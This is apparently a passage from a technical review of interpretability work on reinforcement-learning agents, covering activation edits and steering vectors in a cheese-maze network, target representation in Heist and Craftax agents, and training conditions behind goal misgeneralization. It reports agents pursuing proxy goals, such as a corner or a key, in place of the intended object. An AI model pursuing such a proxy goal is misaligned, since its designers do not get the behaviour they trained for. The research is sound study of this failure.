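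They also checked whether the negative activations in channel 55 matter by setting the channel to −0.2 everywhere except at the target, where they put a high positive value. The mouse went to the target about as readily as before and was slightly less attracted to the real cheese, presumably because the replacement had erased the positive patch there. So the channel seems to influence the mouse mainly through its positive peak. This agrees with the resampling test, where swapping in background values from an unrelated maze made little difference as long as the peak stayed in place.

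The value of +5.5 is a weak point because it is about nine times the channel's usual peak, and the researchers chose it by trying different values on a single maze. A later project on another Procgen game, *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, found that most of its successful edits of this kind needed values beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activations. Its author warns that such edits may exploit structure in the network's weights without imitating how the network normally works. The same caution applies to channel 55. The mouse's response to an extreme value shows that the later layers can turn a peak in this channel into movement towards a place, but not how much they rely on the usual peak of 0.6. The resampling test is better evidence of this because it uses only values that the network produces by itself.

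### Scoring how well an edit works

To compare edits, Mini and colleagues needed a score for how strongly the mouse tends towards a given square. Multiplying the probabilities of each move along the path gives the chance that the mouse goes there without a detour, but this product shrinks with distance even if the mouse is equally likely to make the right move at every step.

They therefore used the normalised path probability, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities along the path:

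P = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of steps and *p*ᵢ is the probability of the correct move at step *i*. Only one shortest path leads to each square, so the score is well defined. If the three moves to a square have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, their product is 0.36 and the score is its cube root, about 0.71. A mouse that makes the correct move 90% of the time scores 0.9 at any distance.

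In the three-step example, a score of 0.71 means that the mouse walks straight to the square 36% of the time, not 71%. (It may also arrive after a pause or a wrong turn, but the score doesn't count these arrivals.) Because the score is a geometric mean, it can also be high when the mouse almost always chooses the other branch at the decision square. If that move has a probability of 0.01 and the other 19 moves on the path are certain, the score is still 0.79.

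Mini and colleagues removed the cheese from the mazes, targeted every open square in turn, and averaged the scores. In 13 by 13 mazes, editing channel 55 alone scored 0.647, and editing all eleven channels, with one activation in each set to +1.0, scored 0.695. They call this a slight improvement. It is slight for a single step, but the same increase at each step of a ten-step path would roughly double the chance of walking straight to the target.

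Enlarging the edit to channel 55 did not make it work as well as the eleven-channel edit, so the other channels contribute something that a larger edit to channel 55 cannot replace. The objection about extreme values also applies less to the eleven-channel edit, because +1.0 is much closer to channel 55's usual peak.

### Why distant targets resist

The edits work best for squares on or near the route from the mouse's starting square to the top-right corner. With the seven effective channels, the average score over 100 mazes was about 0.9 for targets on that route and below 0.3 for targets 25 steps away from it. The average also fell as the mazes got larger. (The first post had suggested, from one example, that a larger maze might be easier to steer in.)

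Part of the reason is that the mouse rarely goes to such places even without an edit. The edit has to overcome the mouse's tendency to head for the top right at each junction where the target lies in another direction. The researchers checked this by dividing the score with the edit by the score without it. On average, the ratio stayed above 1 at every distance they plotted. The edit therefore still pulls the mouse towards distant targets, but from a much lower starting score, and often not by enough to get it there.

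The way the agent treats real cheese also helps explain the edit's failures. The agent often passes up cheese that is far from the top-right corner, so if the edit works by imitating cheese, the agent should pass up a distant false target too. Resampling showed the same pattern. When the substituted activations came from a maze with cheese in the bottom-right corner, the agent usually went to the top right, much as it does when real cheese is far from the region it prefers. These failures limit what a researcher can do with the edit, but they are what we would expect if the later layers treat the edited activation as they treat cheese.

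Turner guessed, without counting, that by editing about eleven activations the team could send the mouse to the top-left corner of the largest mazes 50% of the time and to the bottom-right corner 14% of the time. The two corners are equally far, in a straight line, from the mouse's starting square and from the top-right corner. If the difference in success rates is real, distance from the top right can't fully explain it, and something else in the network must contribute, such as a stronger tendency to go up than to go right.

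### Real cheese works better than any edit

Mini and colleagues placed real cheese on each target square and scored the unmodified network the same way. The real cheese drew the mouse to the targets more strongly than any of their edits did. They conclude that the network must have mechanisms for seeking cheese besides the eleven channels.

The conclusion is probably right, but the comparison alone doesn't establish it, because the edit only crudely imitates cheese's effect on these channels. The edit sets one activation in each channel to the same value, whereas real cheese produces a patch of activations of varying strength, in the proportions that the later layers learned to use. Real cheese might work better only because it produces a more natural signal in the eleven channels.

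A cleaner experiment would give the eleven channels the exact activations they have when cheese is on the target square, and give the other 117 channels their activations from the same maze without cheese. If the mouse then went to the target as reliably as it goes to real cheese, the eleven channels would be enough to steer it. Any shortfall would measure how much of the cheese's influence doesn't pass through them. The reverse swap, with cheese information only in the 117 channels, would show how well those channels can steer the mouse without the eleven.

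Even without this experiment, there is fairly good evidence that the network also gets the cheese's location from outside the eleven channels. Giving all eleven a false position left the most probable action unchanged in 60% of the mazes, which is hard to explain if the mouse had no other source for the real position. The evidence that the channels help steer the mouse is stronger, since changing only their contents changes where it goes, in a direction the researcher can choose.

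Information about where to go is also spread widely through the last convolutional layer. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (2023) set 16 of the most important-looking channels in that layer to zero. In the maze shown, the mouse's moves changed a good deal but still led to the cheese.

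## What do the cheese vector and the top-right vector change?

Besides editing the eleven cheese-tracking channels, Mini and colleagues tried editing every channel in the layer. They recorded how the layer changes when a maze contains cheese, then subtracted that change while the mouse was playing. The mouse mostly ignored the cheese. The evidence mostly favours the explanation that the subtraction just hid the cheese from the later layers, rather than removing part of what makes the mouse go for it.

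### Making and using the cheese vector

Let *A*(*m*, *c*, *s*) be the layer's activations when the network sees maze *m* with the cheese at *c* and the mouse at *s*, and let *s*₀ be the mouse's starting square. The cheese vector is

*v* = *A*(*m*, *c*, *s*₀) − *A*(*m*, no cheese, *s*₀)

and the edited activations are

*A*′(*m*, *c*, *s*) = *A*(*m*, *c*, *s*) + α*v*

where a coefficient α of −1 subtracts the vector and +1 adds it. To make the mouse ignore the cheese in a maze, the researchers did the following:

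1. With the mouse on its starting square, they ran the network on the maze and stored the layer's activations.
2. They removed the cheese from the maze, changed nothing else, and ran the network again.
3. They subtracted the second set of activations from the first to get *v*.
4. They put the cheese back and let the mouse play. On every forward pass they subtracted the same *v* and let the remaining layers finish as usual.

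When the mouse is on its starting square, subtracting *v* gives exactly the activations for the maze without cheese, so the network must act as if there were none. This is no longer guaranteed once the mouse moves. Suppose that while the mouse is at the start, an activation near the cheese is 0.6 with the cheese and −0.2 without it, so its entry in *v* is 0.8. If the activation rises to 0.9 when the mouse comes close, subtracting 0.8 leaves 0.1, which may differ from what the network would compute with the mouse in the same place and no cheese.

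However, the guarantee is lost only where the cheese and the mouse interact. If no activation depends on a patch of the image that contains both the cheese and either the mouse or its starting square, the cheese changes the activations in the same way wherever the mouse is, and subtracting the vector still removes that change exactly. Patches are wide at this depth, so the removal will often be inexact, but some of the edit's success follows from the way the researchers made the vector.

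A reader of the post by Mini and colleagues argued similarly that subtracting the cheese from the pixels would erase it from the picture, and so expected the method to work at every layer up to the one where the network starts planning its moves. Turner recalled that only one layer had given good results, but had not checked recently. That is hard to explain, because subtraction ought to work at least as well in the earliest layers, where patches are small and seldom contain both the cheese and the mouse. Someone should rerun the test before drawing conclusions about where planning begins.

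### Showing a whole policy with arrows

A single run shows only the squares the mouse happens to visit, and chance affects each move. The researchers therefore drew the policy as a field of arrows. They put the mouse on each open square in turn, ran one forward pass, and drew an arrow with these components:

- horizontal: P(right) − P(left)
- vertical: P(up) − P(down)

If the probabilities are 0.7 for right, 0.1 for left, 0.03 for up, 0.07 for down and 0.1 for staying put, the arrow is (0.6, −0.04), so it is long and points almost straight right. To show what an edit does, the researchers drew one plot before the edit, one after it, and a third showing the differences between them.

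Each arrow reduces five probabilities to two numbers, which loses some information. A square with no arrow could mean that the mouse would stay put or that it is equally likely to go left and right. The plots are good for noticing a pattern, but a count over many mazes requires a single number from each maze.

### Subtracting works and adding doesn't

Mini and colleagues measured the probability of stepping towards the cheese at the decision square in 100 mazes, with and without subtracting each maze's own cheese vector. The subtraction lowered the median probability from 0.81 to 0.03. The probability rose noticeably in only one maze, by 0.005.

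Most of the lost probability went to the step towards the top-right corner. The probability of staying put or turning back hardly changed, so the edit had not simply made the mouse erratic. The researchers also added random numbers of about the same size as the vector's entries, which made the policy somewhat incoherent in the maze they show.

Adding the cheese vector had no measurable effect. The researchers first thought that the vector might contain a general motivation to seek cheese, in which case adding it should have made the mouse more likely to go to the cheese. That probability had room to rise, since it started below 0.81 in half the mazes.

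Turner later repeated the subtraction on the other networks in the series. He had predicted with 80% confidence that it would visibly work on at least 7 of the 14. It worked on every network that ever goes out of its way for cheese, although the 2 by 2 network does this so rarely that its result is ambiguous. The post mostly shows one maze per network, so the results are good evidence that the effect is common, but they don't measure its size.

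Two of these networks don't quite fit the pattern. In the 6 by 6 network, adding the vector did increase cheese-seeking in the one maze Turner mentions. In the 14 by 14 network, subtracting it made the mouse weakly avoid the cheese, which is more than hiding the cheese should do. Turner suggests that a smaller coefficient might have worked better for that network.

### The vector belongs to a place

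The researchers also took the vector from one maze and subtracted it in another. The vector from the maze with seed 0 worked in the maze with seed 795, which has different walls and colours but the cheese at the same position in the image. It had no effect in the maze with seed 3. In general, a vector transferred only if the new maze had its cheese within about two squares of the original position. The researchers judged this from plots and give no success rate.

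A tolerance of about two squares makes sense for this layer. Its activation grid is coarser than the maze, so moving the cheese two squares shifts its pattern by little more than one position, and the old and new patterns still overlap.

The failure in maze 3 is also a better control than the random numbers, because it shows that a real cheese vector, with a realistic size and structure, can leave the policy unchanged when applied in the wrong place.

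By contrast, Hilton and colleagues' buzzsaw edit in CoinRun applied at every position in the image. A vector tied to one place wouldn't suit buzzsaws, which move across the image as the character runs.

### Comparison with a maze that has no cheese

If subtracting the cheese vector hides the cheese, the mouse should behave as an unedited mouse would in the same maze without cheese. Mini and colleagues compared the arrow plots for these two conditions. The plots were practically identical in mazes 0 and 12 but differed in maze 7.

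The paper reports that the two conditions often match, with exceptions in a few mazes, but it gives no count. It concludes that hiding the cheese's location is an important but incomplete approximation of what the vector does. That seems right. The edit must match real removal on the starting square, so any mismatch must come from squares where the mouse's position changes the cheese's effect. This could explain maze 7, a simple U-shaped corridor that is probably small, so the mouse is never far from the cheese. Testing many mazes would show whether the mismatches are largest when the mouse is close to the cheese.

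### Not registering cheese, or not wanting it?

In a maze with one piece of cheese, a mouse would behave the same whether it no longer detected the cheese or no longer wanted it. The 100-maze result therefore can't distinguish between these explanations, however large the drop.

The transfer tests can distinguish between these explanations. An agent that had stopped wanting cheese should ignore it anywhere, including in maze 3. The mouse stopped responding to cheese only near the position the researchers had used to make the vector, which fits much better with the agent no longer registering cheese at that spot. Peli Grietzer proposed this explanation during the project and expected it to explain why adding the vector failed too, since a stronger signal in the same place would add no information if the network already detected the cheese well.

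The network's lack of memory is another reason to expect this. *Policy Gradient Steering* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2026) points out that such a network's activations before a decision depend only on its current observation. Any difference between two forward passes must therefore come from a difference between the two images. For the cheese vector, the images differ only in whether there is cheese at one position.

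Poupart and colleagues tried building a vector from the agent's choices instead. They trained agents to reach a goal by either of two routes, then subtracted the average activations on lower-route runs from those on upper-route runs. Adding this vector left the probability of the upper route at 0.41, compared with 0.43 without it. At the fork, the agent sees the same image on both kinds of run, so the activations there are identical. The averages differ only because of what the agent sees after it has chosen. When they used gradients to calculate which change in activations would make the upper route more likely, the probability rose to 0.82. So a vector that changes a preference can exist in this kind of network, but subtracting the averages didn't find it.

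The cheese vector may contain more than the cheese's position, because by the middle of the network some activations could already reflect how attractive the cheese is. But any such signal would have to be tied to one place in the image, because the vector fails elsewhere.

### Making a top-right vector

Peli Grietzer had noticed that the mouse is more strongly drawn to the top right when the open squares reach closer to the extreme corner. Turner used this observation to make a second vector. The altered maze, *m*′, is the original maze with a corridor opened to the extreme top-right corner. The mouse is on its starting square in both mazes, and the cheese stays where it was:

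*u* = *A*(*m*′, *c*, *s*₀) − *A*(*m*, *c*, *s*₀)

(The main-text formula in Mini and colleagues' paper reverses the subtraction and leaves the cheese out of one maze. This must be a slip, since the paper's appendix and Turner's post both describe the version above.) The corner has to be reachable. In Turner's experience, opening an isolated square there is not enough.

In maze 0, the unedited mouse settles in the right-hand part of the maze, well below the top-right corner. With *u* added at every step, it goes up the right-most column to the corner instead of down. Across 100 mazes, adding the vector clearly raised the probability of stepping towards the corner at the decision square. The vector usually had less effect in small mazes, and Turner couldn't explain why.

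The size of the coefficient matters less than one might expect. In maze 0, a coefficient of 0.5 had a minor effect and 1 a strong one, but going from 1 to 5 added little. The policy was still roughly sensible at 10, but at 20 it broke down and the mouse became much more likely to move down or left.

Subtracting the vector did almost nothing. The mouse was no less likely to head for the top right in the 100 mazes.

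Turner's transfer tests again suggest that the vector represents a place in the image. The vector from maze 0 worked in maze 2. In maze 28, it made the mouse tend to go up and then right, but not quite reach the corner. Adding the vector from maze 1 in the much larger maze 60 made the mouse navigate competently to the middle.

Turner calls this last path strange, but it has a simple explanation. Maze 1 is only 3 by 3 squares and sits in the centre of the padded image, so its top-right corner is near the middle of the image. If the new corridor stayed within the small maze, the vector represents an open path in the middle of the image, which is where the mouse went. If the vector simply made the mouse keener on the top right, the mouse should have gone to the top right of maze 60.

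### Why each vector works in only one direction

Turner was puzzled that the cheese vector works only when subtracted and the top-right vector only when added. This makes sense if each vector represents a feature of the maze, because the test mazes contained cheese but not the extra corridor.

| Vector | The feature it stands for | In the test mazes | Adding it | Subtracting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
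| Cheese | cheese at one position | present | no measurable effect | the mouse mostly ignores the cheese |
| Top-right | an open path to the extreme corner | absent | the mouse is drawn to the corner | no measurable effect |

Subtracting the cheese vector removes the signal for cheese that is in the maze, and adding the top-right vector supplies a signal for a path that is missing. Adding the cheese vector only signals cheese that is already there, and subtracting the top-right vector removes the signal for a path that doesn't exist.

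A reader of Turner's post proposed much the same explanation for the top-right vector. In this explanation, the agent values going up, going right and reaching the cheese, and the vector makes the network register an open path to the corner. Going there then looks more rewarding, although the agent's values haven't changed. Mini and colleagues prefer the hypothesis that the network tracks a "priority" for going to the top right and that the vector raises it. If so, subtracting the vector should lower the priority, but it doesn't seem to.

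Part of the mechanism may be quite simple. The next layers begin with a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose an activation is −0.2 without the corridor and 0.6 with it. Adding the vector turns −0.2 into 0.6, which passes through. Subtracting it gives −1.0, and ReLU turns both −0.2 and −1.0 into zero. (Negative values can still have some influence, because another connection bypasses this step.)

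However, ReLU doesn't explain why adding the cheese vector fails. With the same numbers, doubling the cheese's signal would raise an activation from 0.6 to 1.4, and ReLU passes both values on unchanged. Some later part of the network must respond about equally to a normal signal and an exaggerated one. The 6 by 6 network suggests that this isn't true of every network. Another reader suggested adding the vector in increasing amounts and measuring how the next few layers respond, which would show where the effect levels off.

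Two simpler tests would check the explanation in the table. Adding the cheese vector in a maze without cheese should attract the mouse to the empty spot, and subtracting the top-right vector in a maze that has the corridor should weaken the pull of the corner. Neither the paper nor Turner's post reports these tests.

### What the asymmetries imply about the agent's goals

When subtracting the cheese vector makes the mouse act as if the cheese were absent, the mouse usually heads for the top right. An agent that pursued only cheese would have no reason to prefer that direction, so this supports the mixture hypothesis, though removing the cheese from the maze shows it more cleanly. Adding the vector fails to strengthen cheese-seeking, which is evidence against the idea that the vector sets how strongly the mouse seeks cheese. The network may still have some other way of controlling this.

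The top-right vector provides more evidence about the corner's role. Adding it in maze 0 brings the agent closer to the extreme corner, so the agent can't be pursuing that corner in every maze, or it would already get as close as the walls allow. The corner's influence evidently depends on how the network represents the layout there. But subtracting the vector leaves the agent's usual tendency to go to the top right intact, so an open path to the extreme corner can't be the only source of that tendency.

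### Using both vectors at once

Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the top-right vector made the mouse ignore the cheese and go to the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues were surprised that the two edits didn't interfere. The result is less surprising if each edit mainly changes the activations around one place, because cheese far from the corner and a corridor near the corner will mostly affect different parts of the grid.

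It is also a fairly easy test, since both edits push the mouse away from the cheese and towards the corner at the decision square. The claim in the paper's appendix heading is only that the vectors "sometimes" don't interfere. Turner and others later tried the technique on language models, where adding vectors to activations has since become a common way to change behaviour without retraining.

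## How does a network choose between competing targets?

A maze network that responds to both the cheese and the top-right corner still has to produce one move at a time, so it must turn the two attractions into one direction somewhere between the middle layer that Mini and colleagues edited and the action probabilities. The 2023 post *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, a final project from the ARENA training programme, looks for this step in the last convolutional layer of the same network, which was trained with cheese in the top-right 5 by 5 squares.

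### One wall and channel 121

One test used two mazes that were identical except for one wall. In one the mouse has to go up to get the cheese, and in the other it has to go right. A channel that hardly changes between the two mazes can't determine whether the mouse goes up or right. Channel 121 changed the most.

The author then rotated both mazes by quarter turns, which gives eight mazes, and added up the channel's activations in each. The totals were 36.7 and 35.3 in the two mazes where the path to the cheese leads up, and between 1.4 and 10.4 in the other six. (These activations come after a ReLU, so none of them is negative and they can't cancel out.)

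Channel 121 has high activations only around the mouse. It seems to encode a direction for the mouse to take, whereas the cheese-tracking channels in the middle of the network mark where the cheese is. The sum of channel 121's activations is only a convenient summary, because it ignores where around the mouse they lie.

The author also checked random mazes of 25 by 25 squares. When the cheese was in the training region, a total above 30 meant that the path to the cheese almost certainly led up. High totals were a much less reliable sign of an upward path when the cheese was elsewhere.

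### The same signal leads to the corner

For the next test, the author put the mouse on the decision square in 2,000 mazes where channel 121's total was above 30. The cheese was inside the training region in 1,000 of these mazes and outside it in the other 1,000. The table compares where "up" led with the mouse's most probable move.

| Where up leads, and what the mouse does | Cheese in the training region | Cheese elsewhere |
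|---|---|---|
| To the cheese, and the mouse goes up | 99.5% | 34.7% |
| To the corner, and the mouse goes up | 0.2% | 60.4% |
| To the cheese, and the mouse doesn't go up | 0% | 4.4% |
| To the corner, and the mouse doesn't go up | 0.3% | 0.5% |

The mouse goes up in 99.7% of the first group and 95.1% of the second, so the later layers respond to a high total in much the same way in both. But going up nearly always leads to the cheese in the training region, while elsewhere it more often leads to the corner.

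The author warns that the contrast is probably exaggerated, since the test did not control for distance. In training-like mazes, the decision square is on average closer to both the cheese and the corner.

Channel 73 does for "right" almost exactly what channel 121 does for "up". When its total was high and the cheese was outside the training region, the mouse went right in 98% of mazes, though going right led to the cheese in only 33%. The results were so similar that the author checked three times that they hadn't analysed the same channel twice.

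Of the ten channels with the largest effects in the original comparison, seven seem to represent one direction each and three a pair, such as "down or left". The author tested only channels 121 and 73 on random mazes, so the other labels are provisional. The author also wonders whether channels match directions this clearly because of the maze generator, which builds every maze on a regular grid. On many squares, the mouse can only move up or down, or only left or right. A network trained on less regular mazes might have no clear "go up" channel.

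### Silencing the channel

A channel's activity could correlate with upward moves without causing them. To test whether channel 121 causes them, the author made 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where going up should seldom help, and ran the agent in each maze with and without the channel set to zero. If the channel causes upward moves, setting it to zero should help the agent find the cheese.

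| | Original agent found the cheese | Original agent did not |
|---|---|---|
| Silenced agent found the cheese | 36.6% | 15.7% |
| Silenced agent did not | 3.5% | 42.2% |

Silencing the channel raised the success rate from about 40% to 52%. The silenced agent succeeded where the original failed in 157 mazes, and the reverse happened in 35. Chance differences between two runs should favour each agent about equally often. The four cells in the post's table add up to only 98%, which leaves about 20 mazes unaccounted for. Adding them all to the 35 would still leave 157 against 55, so they can't change the conclusion that silencing the channel helped.

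The author concludes that high values in channel 121 cause the mouse to go up. This is probably right, but the test counted pieces of cheese reached, not upward moves. Any damage that weakened the mouse's tendency to go to the top right might have helped it reach the cheese in these mazes. Silencing channel 73 in the same mazes would be a good control, because losing the push to the right should make the bottom-right corner harder to reach.

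The measured improvement also applies only to fairly small mazes. The author used mazes of 15 by 15 squares because the agent hardly ever finds cheese in the bottom-right corner of the largest ones. Both versions of the agent failed in 42.2% of the mazes, so much of the pull towards the top right evidently doesn't depend on this channel.

### Adding up the votes

The author hypothesizes that each of these channels works like a vote for a direction. Some channels are active for the direction of the cheese and others for that of the corner. The last layers add up the votes, and the mouse favors the direction with the larger total. Suppose the votes raise the score for "up" to 3 and for "right" to 2, with negligible scores for the other actions. Softmax then gives "up" a probability of *e*³/(*e*³ + *e*²), or about 73%.

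This hypothesis would explain why the agent is inconsistent from maze to maze. It also fits the effect of distance on the agent's choices, since channel 121 is less likely to point to the cheese when the cheese is further from the corner. But, as the author acknowledges, it doesn't explain why a channel is active for one target instead of the other.

A reader of the post connected the hypothesis to shard theory, the view that a trained network contains several motivational circuits, each active in certain situations, whose outputs combine into a decision. The author agreed that the hypothesis fits the theory. But channel 121 doesn't look like a circuit for one target, because it is active both when "up" leads to the cheese and when "up" leads to the corner. If the network has separate circuits for the cheese and the corner, they must be elsewhere, probably in earlier layers.

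It is also unclear how much of the choice between targets is made in the last layer. At every decision square in the test, the other target lay in a different direction, yet the mouse went up in 95.1% of the mazes with the cheese outside the training region. Either a total of 30 is enough to outweigh most rival channels, or the earlier layers have usually already determined the choice and the rival channels have low activations. Measuring channels 121 and 73 together on the same decision squares would help distinguish these explanations.

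Researchers have tested this kind of competition more thoroughly in the Sokoban network whose channels hold plans for pushing boxes. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* reports that channels for different directions inhibit one another at the same square until only the strongest stays active. When the researchers cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active. They found the same mechanism in four more networks.

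The Sokoban network, however, chooses between routes for a box rather than between two things the agent might pursue. It also has a memory, so it can make the choice over several steps, while the maze network has to choose within one forward pass.

An agent's choices can also look like a contest of strengths from the outside. Brown and Young fitted scores to the objects in their mazes so that the probability of choosing A over B is 1/(1 + *e*^(−(score of A − score of B))). If an agent chooses A over B 80% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, then under this model it should choose A over C 94% of the time. But very different internal mechanisms could produce the same scores.

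### A separate look at a maze network

Trim and Grayston examined the same kind of competition between targets in their maze network, using action probabilities and saliency maps for individual mazes. In a maze without cheese, the network gave "up" a probability of over 80%. That could have been a habit of going up, so they built a maze where the way towards the top-right corner led left. In that maze, the network gave "left" a probability of 96%.

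With the cheese in the bottom left, the agent had a 69% probability of going right, and the saliency map highlighted the cheese only slightly. In another maze, the cheese and the top-right corner were equally far from the agent. The map was bright near the cheese, yet the agent headed for the corner. Trim and Grayston found this puzzling, but a saliency map shows only that a region affects the output. The cheese could have raised the probability of going towards it while the corner remained the more likely destination.

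One test counts against the idea that the corner is a subgoal the mouse visits on its way to the cheese. If it were, a mouse already in the corner should turn towards the cheese. Instead, the mouse went down with a probability of about 51% and left, towards the cheese, with a probability of less than 10%. However, all of these results come from a single maze.

### Choosing among keys

The maze network was trained to find one object. For a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, researchers studied an agent that has to pursue several objects in turn. They used Heist, another Procgen game, in which the agent collects up to three keys and opens the matching locks to reach a gem. The order is always blue key, green key, red key, then gem.

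The researchers then built a cross-shaped maze without locks and put one of the four objects in each arm. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it went to the blue key first 93% of the time. The keys had become proxies, much like the corner in the cheese maze.

To find out how the network represents its target, the researchers recorded a run through a T-shaped maze. At each step they made four versions of the image, each with a different object at the end of the same arm, and averaged the activations of each channel. The same channels were active for all four objects, including the blue key and the gem, but at different levels. As the agent moved, the averages for different objects rose and fell together, with a mean correlation of 0.956 in the third convolutional layer and 0.931 in the fourth.

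If the level of activation indicates the target, shifting it should change the target. The researchers added the same number to every activation in a layer and let the agent choose in the cross maze.

| Layer | Number added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | Blue key first, 93% |
| Fourth | +4.8 | Green key first, 94% |
| Fourth | −5.8 | Red key first, 52% |
| Second | +0.30 | Red key first, 75% |
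| Second | +0.40 | Gem first, 12% |

The agent could mostly still find its way, though it more often failed to collect anything at the extremes. Shifting the first layer was the most effective way to send it to the gem, and worked 50% of the time.

These are large effects from a crude edit, but the researchers admit it is hard to predict which number will produce which target.

### Regions that go quiet

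The researchers interpret strongly negative activations as marking the parts of the level where the agent still has to go. When the agent collects an object, the activations around the object rise to nearly zero. In one channel of the fourth layer, the average activation rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 at the end.

Adding 4.8 to the activations sends the agent to the green key because higher activations resemble a later stage of the game, when the agent has already collected the blue key. This doesn't explain why subtracting 5.8 favours the red key, which comes last. The researchers suggest some kind of wraparound effect but are unsure.

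They tested the explanation by setting the activations in three arms of the cross maze to zero. The paths stayed open, but the agent went to the remaining arm every time. When they shuffled the objects, the agent still avoided the zeroed arms, whatever was in them. The edit therefore affects places rather than particular keys. Editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce the effect.

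This is better evidence than the uniform shift, because zero is a normal value for these activations and resembles what the network computes after the agent has emptied a region. Some of the edits to the two networks lack this advantage.

| Network | Edit | Are the values within the normal range? |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | Channel 121 set to zero | Yes. Its activations are often close to zero. |
| Maze | Sixteen channels set to zero | Not for all of them. Some important channels never fall to zero. |
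| Heist | Regions set to zero | Yes, for each activation taken singly. |
| Heist | One number added to a whole layer | No. The layer as a whole enters an unfamiliar state. |
| Heist | One activation set to a chosen value | Mostly not. Most successful edits needed values above the 99.9th percentile. |

### Sparse autoencoders

The Heist network might still represent each target separately, with each representation spread across channels so that no single channel reveals it. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains that this can happen because a network represents far more quantities than a layer has activations at one position. Each quantity is therefore spread over several activations, each of which also carries parts of many other quantities.

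A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It turns the layer's activations into a longer list of numbers, called features, and then rebuilds the activations from them. *SAEPO* (2026), a paper on training language models, gives the standard form. For a list of activations *x*, the features *f* and the rebuilt activations *x̂* are

*f* = σ(*W*₁(*x* − *b*)) and *x̂* = *W*₂*f* + *b*

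where *W*₁, *W*₂ and *b* are learned numbers and σ is a function such as ReLU. Training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(|*f*₁| + |*f*₂| + …)

The left-hand term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The other term penalises active features, so most features are zero for any given input. A larger λ leaves fewer features active.

For example, suppose a layer has two channels and represents three objects. Object A adds (1, 0) to the activations, B adds (0, 1) and C adds (1, 1). The activations (1, 1) could then mean C alone or A and B together. If each feature has a direction of length 1, the penalty for rebuilding (1, 1) is √2, or about 1.41, with C's feature and 2 with A's and B's. The penalty is lower for the explanation with one object, so C gets its own feature although the layer has no channel for it.

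The Cape Town researchers trained five such autoencoders on each of two layers, the third and the fourth, with four times as many features as the layer had channels. The agent played about as well with the rebuilt activations as with the originals. The researchers then set one feature at one position to various values and watched where the agent went. Depending on the value, a single feature could send the agent to several objects, just as a single channel could. They conclude that channel sharing is a real property of the network and not a product of mixing.

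The result supports that conclusion less strongly than it seems to, for two reasons. First, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations almost perfectly, which would also happen if λ were too small and the features were nearly copies of the channels. The features would then behave like the channels whether or not anything was hidden. Second, a sparse autoencoder separates quantities that have different directions. If the network represents its target by the level of activation along one direction, a single feature can rebuild every level, and the sparsity penalty gives the autoencoder little reason to learn a separate feature for each key.

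The sharing is also limited to part of the network. In the first convolutional layer, the researchers found individual channels that identified the blue key, the red key or the gem with over 90% accuracy. So the network first detects the objects separately, then combines the signals.

### Why the maze network may be a special case

The maze network has channels that track the cheese, while the Heist network uses the same channels for every target. This is probably because the maze agent only ever had to find cheese, so a channel that marks the cheese can affect later layers in the same way in every maze. In Heist, a key is a target only until the agent collects it, and the agent has to navigate to each object in the same way. Using shared channels to represent where to go next lets the network apply the same navigation skills to every target.

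The fixed order of the keys may matter as much as their number. When targets always come in the same order, a single value that rises as the agent progresses is enough to indicate which one is next. That wouldn't work if the order varied, so the Heist network may also be a special case.

The two networks also differ in ways unrelated to the number of targets. The Heist network has five convolutional layers instead of 15 and fewer spare channels, and it trained on an unlimited supply of levels. A fair comparison would require training the same network on single-target and multi-target versions of one game.

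A third case is an agent for Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to *Minecraft* that rewards many different achievements. The agent's network is a transformer with about 5 million parameters. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* reports an attempt to predict from the network's activations what the agent would do next, such as which item it would gather. The predictions were accurate, but predictions from the game's observations alone were about as good. The author infers that the agent has no explicit representation of its goals.

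That doesn't follow from the predictions, because the cheese's position can also be read from the image of a maze, yet the maze network still has channels that carry it and affect where the mouse goes. A better reason for doubt is that steering the Craftax agent with the directions found this way didn't make it pursue other goals.

Changing the network's parameters worked better. The author trained copies of the agent on single tasks, such as hunting cows, then copied the parameters that had changed most into the original network. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million parameters was enough to make the original agent do about as well on the task as the retrained copy. When the author copied the parameters for two tasks at once, the agent mostly pursued both. The author interprets this to mean that the agent has sets of reflexes tied to particular tasks, with no general mechanism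 that could be directed at any goal. The experiment shows how few parameters have to change to give the agent a new priority, but because those changes came from additional training, it doesn't show how the original agent chose among the tasks it already knew.

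## What in training decides which goal is learned?

Ordinary CoinRun training rewards agents equally for heading to the coin or to the end of the level, yet they usually run past the coin when it is moved. To find out why agents learn the proxy goal, researchers have changed the training levels and looked at how much must change before the agent pursues the intended object.

### A few moved coins are enough

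Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents, each with the coin placed randomly in a larger share of the training levels. Placing it randomly in just 2% of levels made the agents much less likely to run past the coin, and larger shares reduced this further.

The incentive to learn about the coin was tiny when only 2% of levels placed it at random. An agent that ignores coins still bumps into roughly half of the randomly placed ones, judging by the blind baseline player of Armstrong and colleagues. Ignoring the coin would therefore reduce reward by about 0.02 × 0.45 × 10 = 0.09 per level, less than 1% of what the agent can earn. Such a small incentive can be enough because heading for the coin earns just as much as heading for the end in the other 98% of levels.

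So the original failure can't be due to the network being unable to detect coins or learn to go to them. Any built-in bias towards moving right must also be weak, since about 2,000 levels with randomly placed coins largely overcame it. But these agents had trained on the same kind of level they were tested on, so the result doesn't show that they would cope with a change they hadn't seen in training.

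### How far the object has to move

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues varied the coin's distance from the end of the level. They report that agents trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level went on to collect coins anywhere in it.

Maze agents need much more variation. Langosco and colleagues widened the region where the cheese could appear from size 1 to size 16 (one step beyond the 15 networks described earlier). The agents did better in fully random mazes as the region grew, but they kept using location as a proxy until it was quite large. This somewhat surprised the researchers, because the corner is a perfect proxy only when the region is size 1. Even the network trained with a 15 by 15 region sometimes doesn't go to the cheese, although that region covers 36% of the largest mazes and the whole of many smaller ones.

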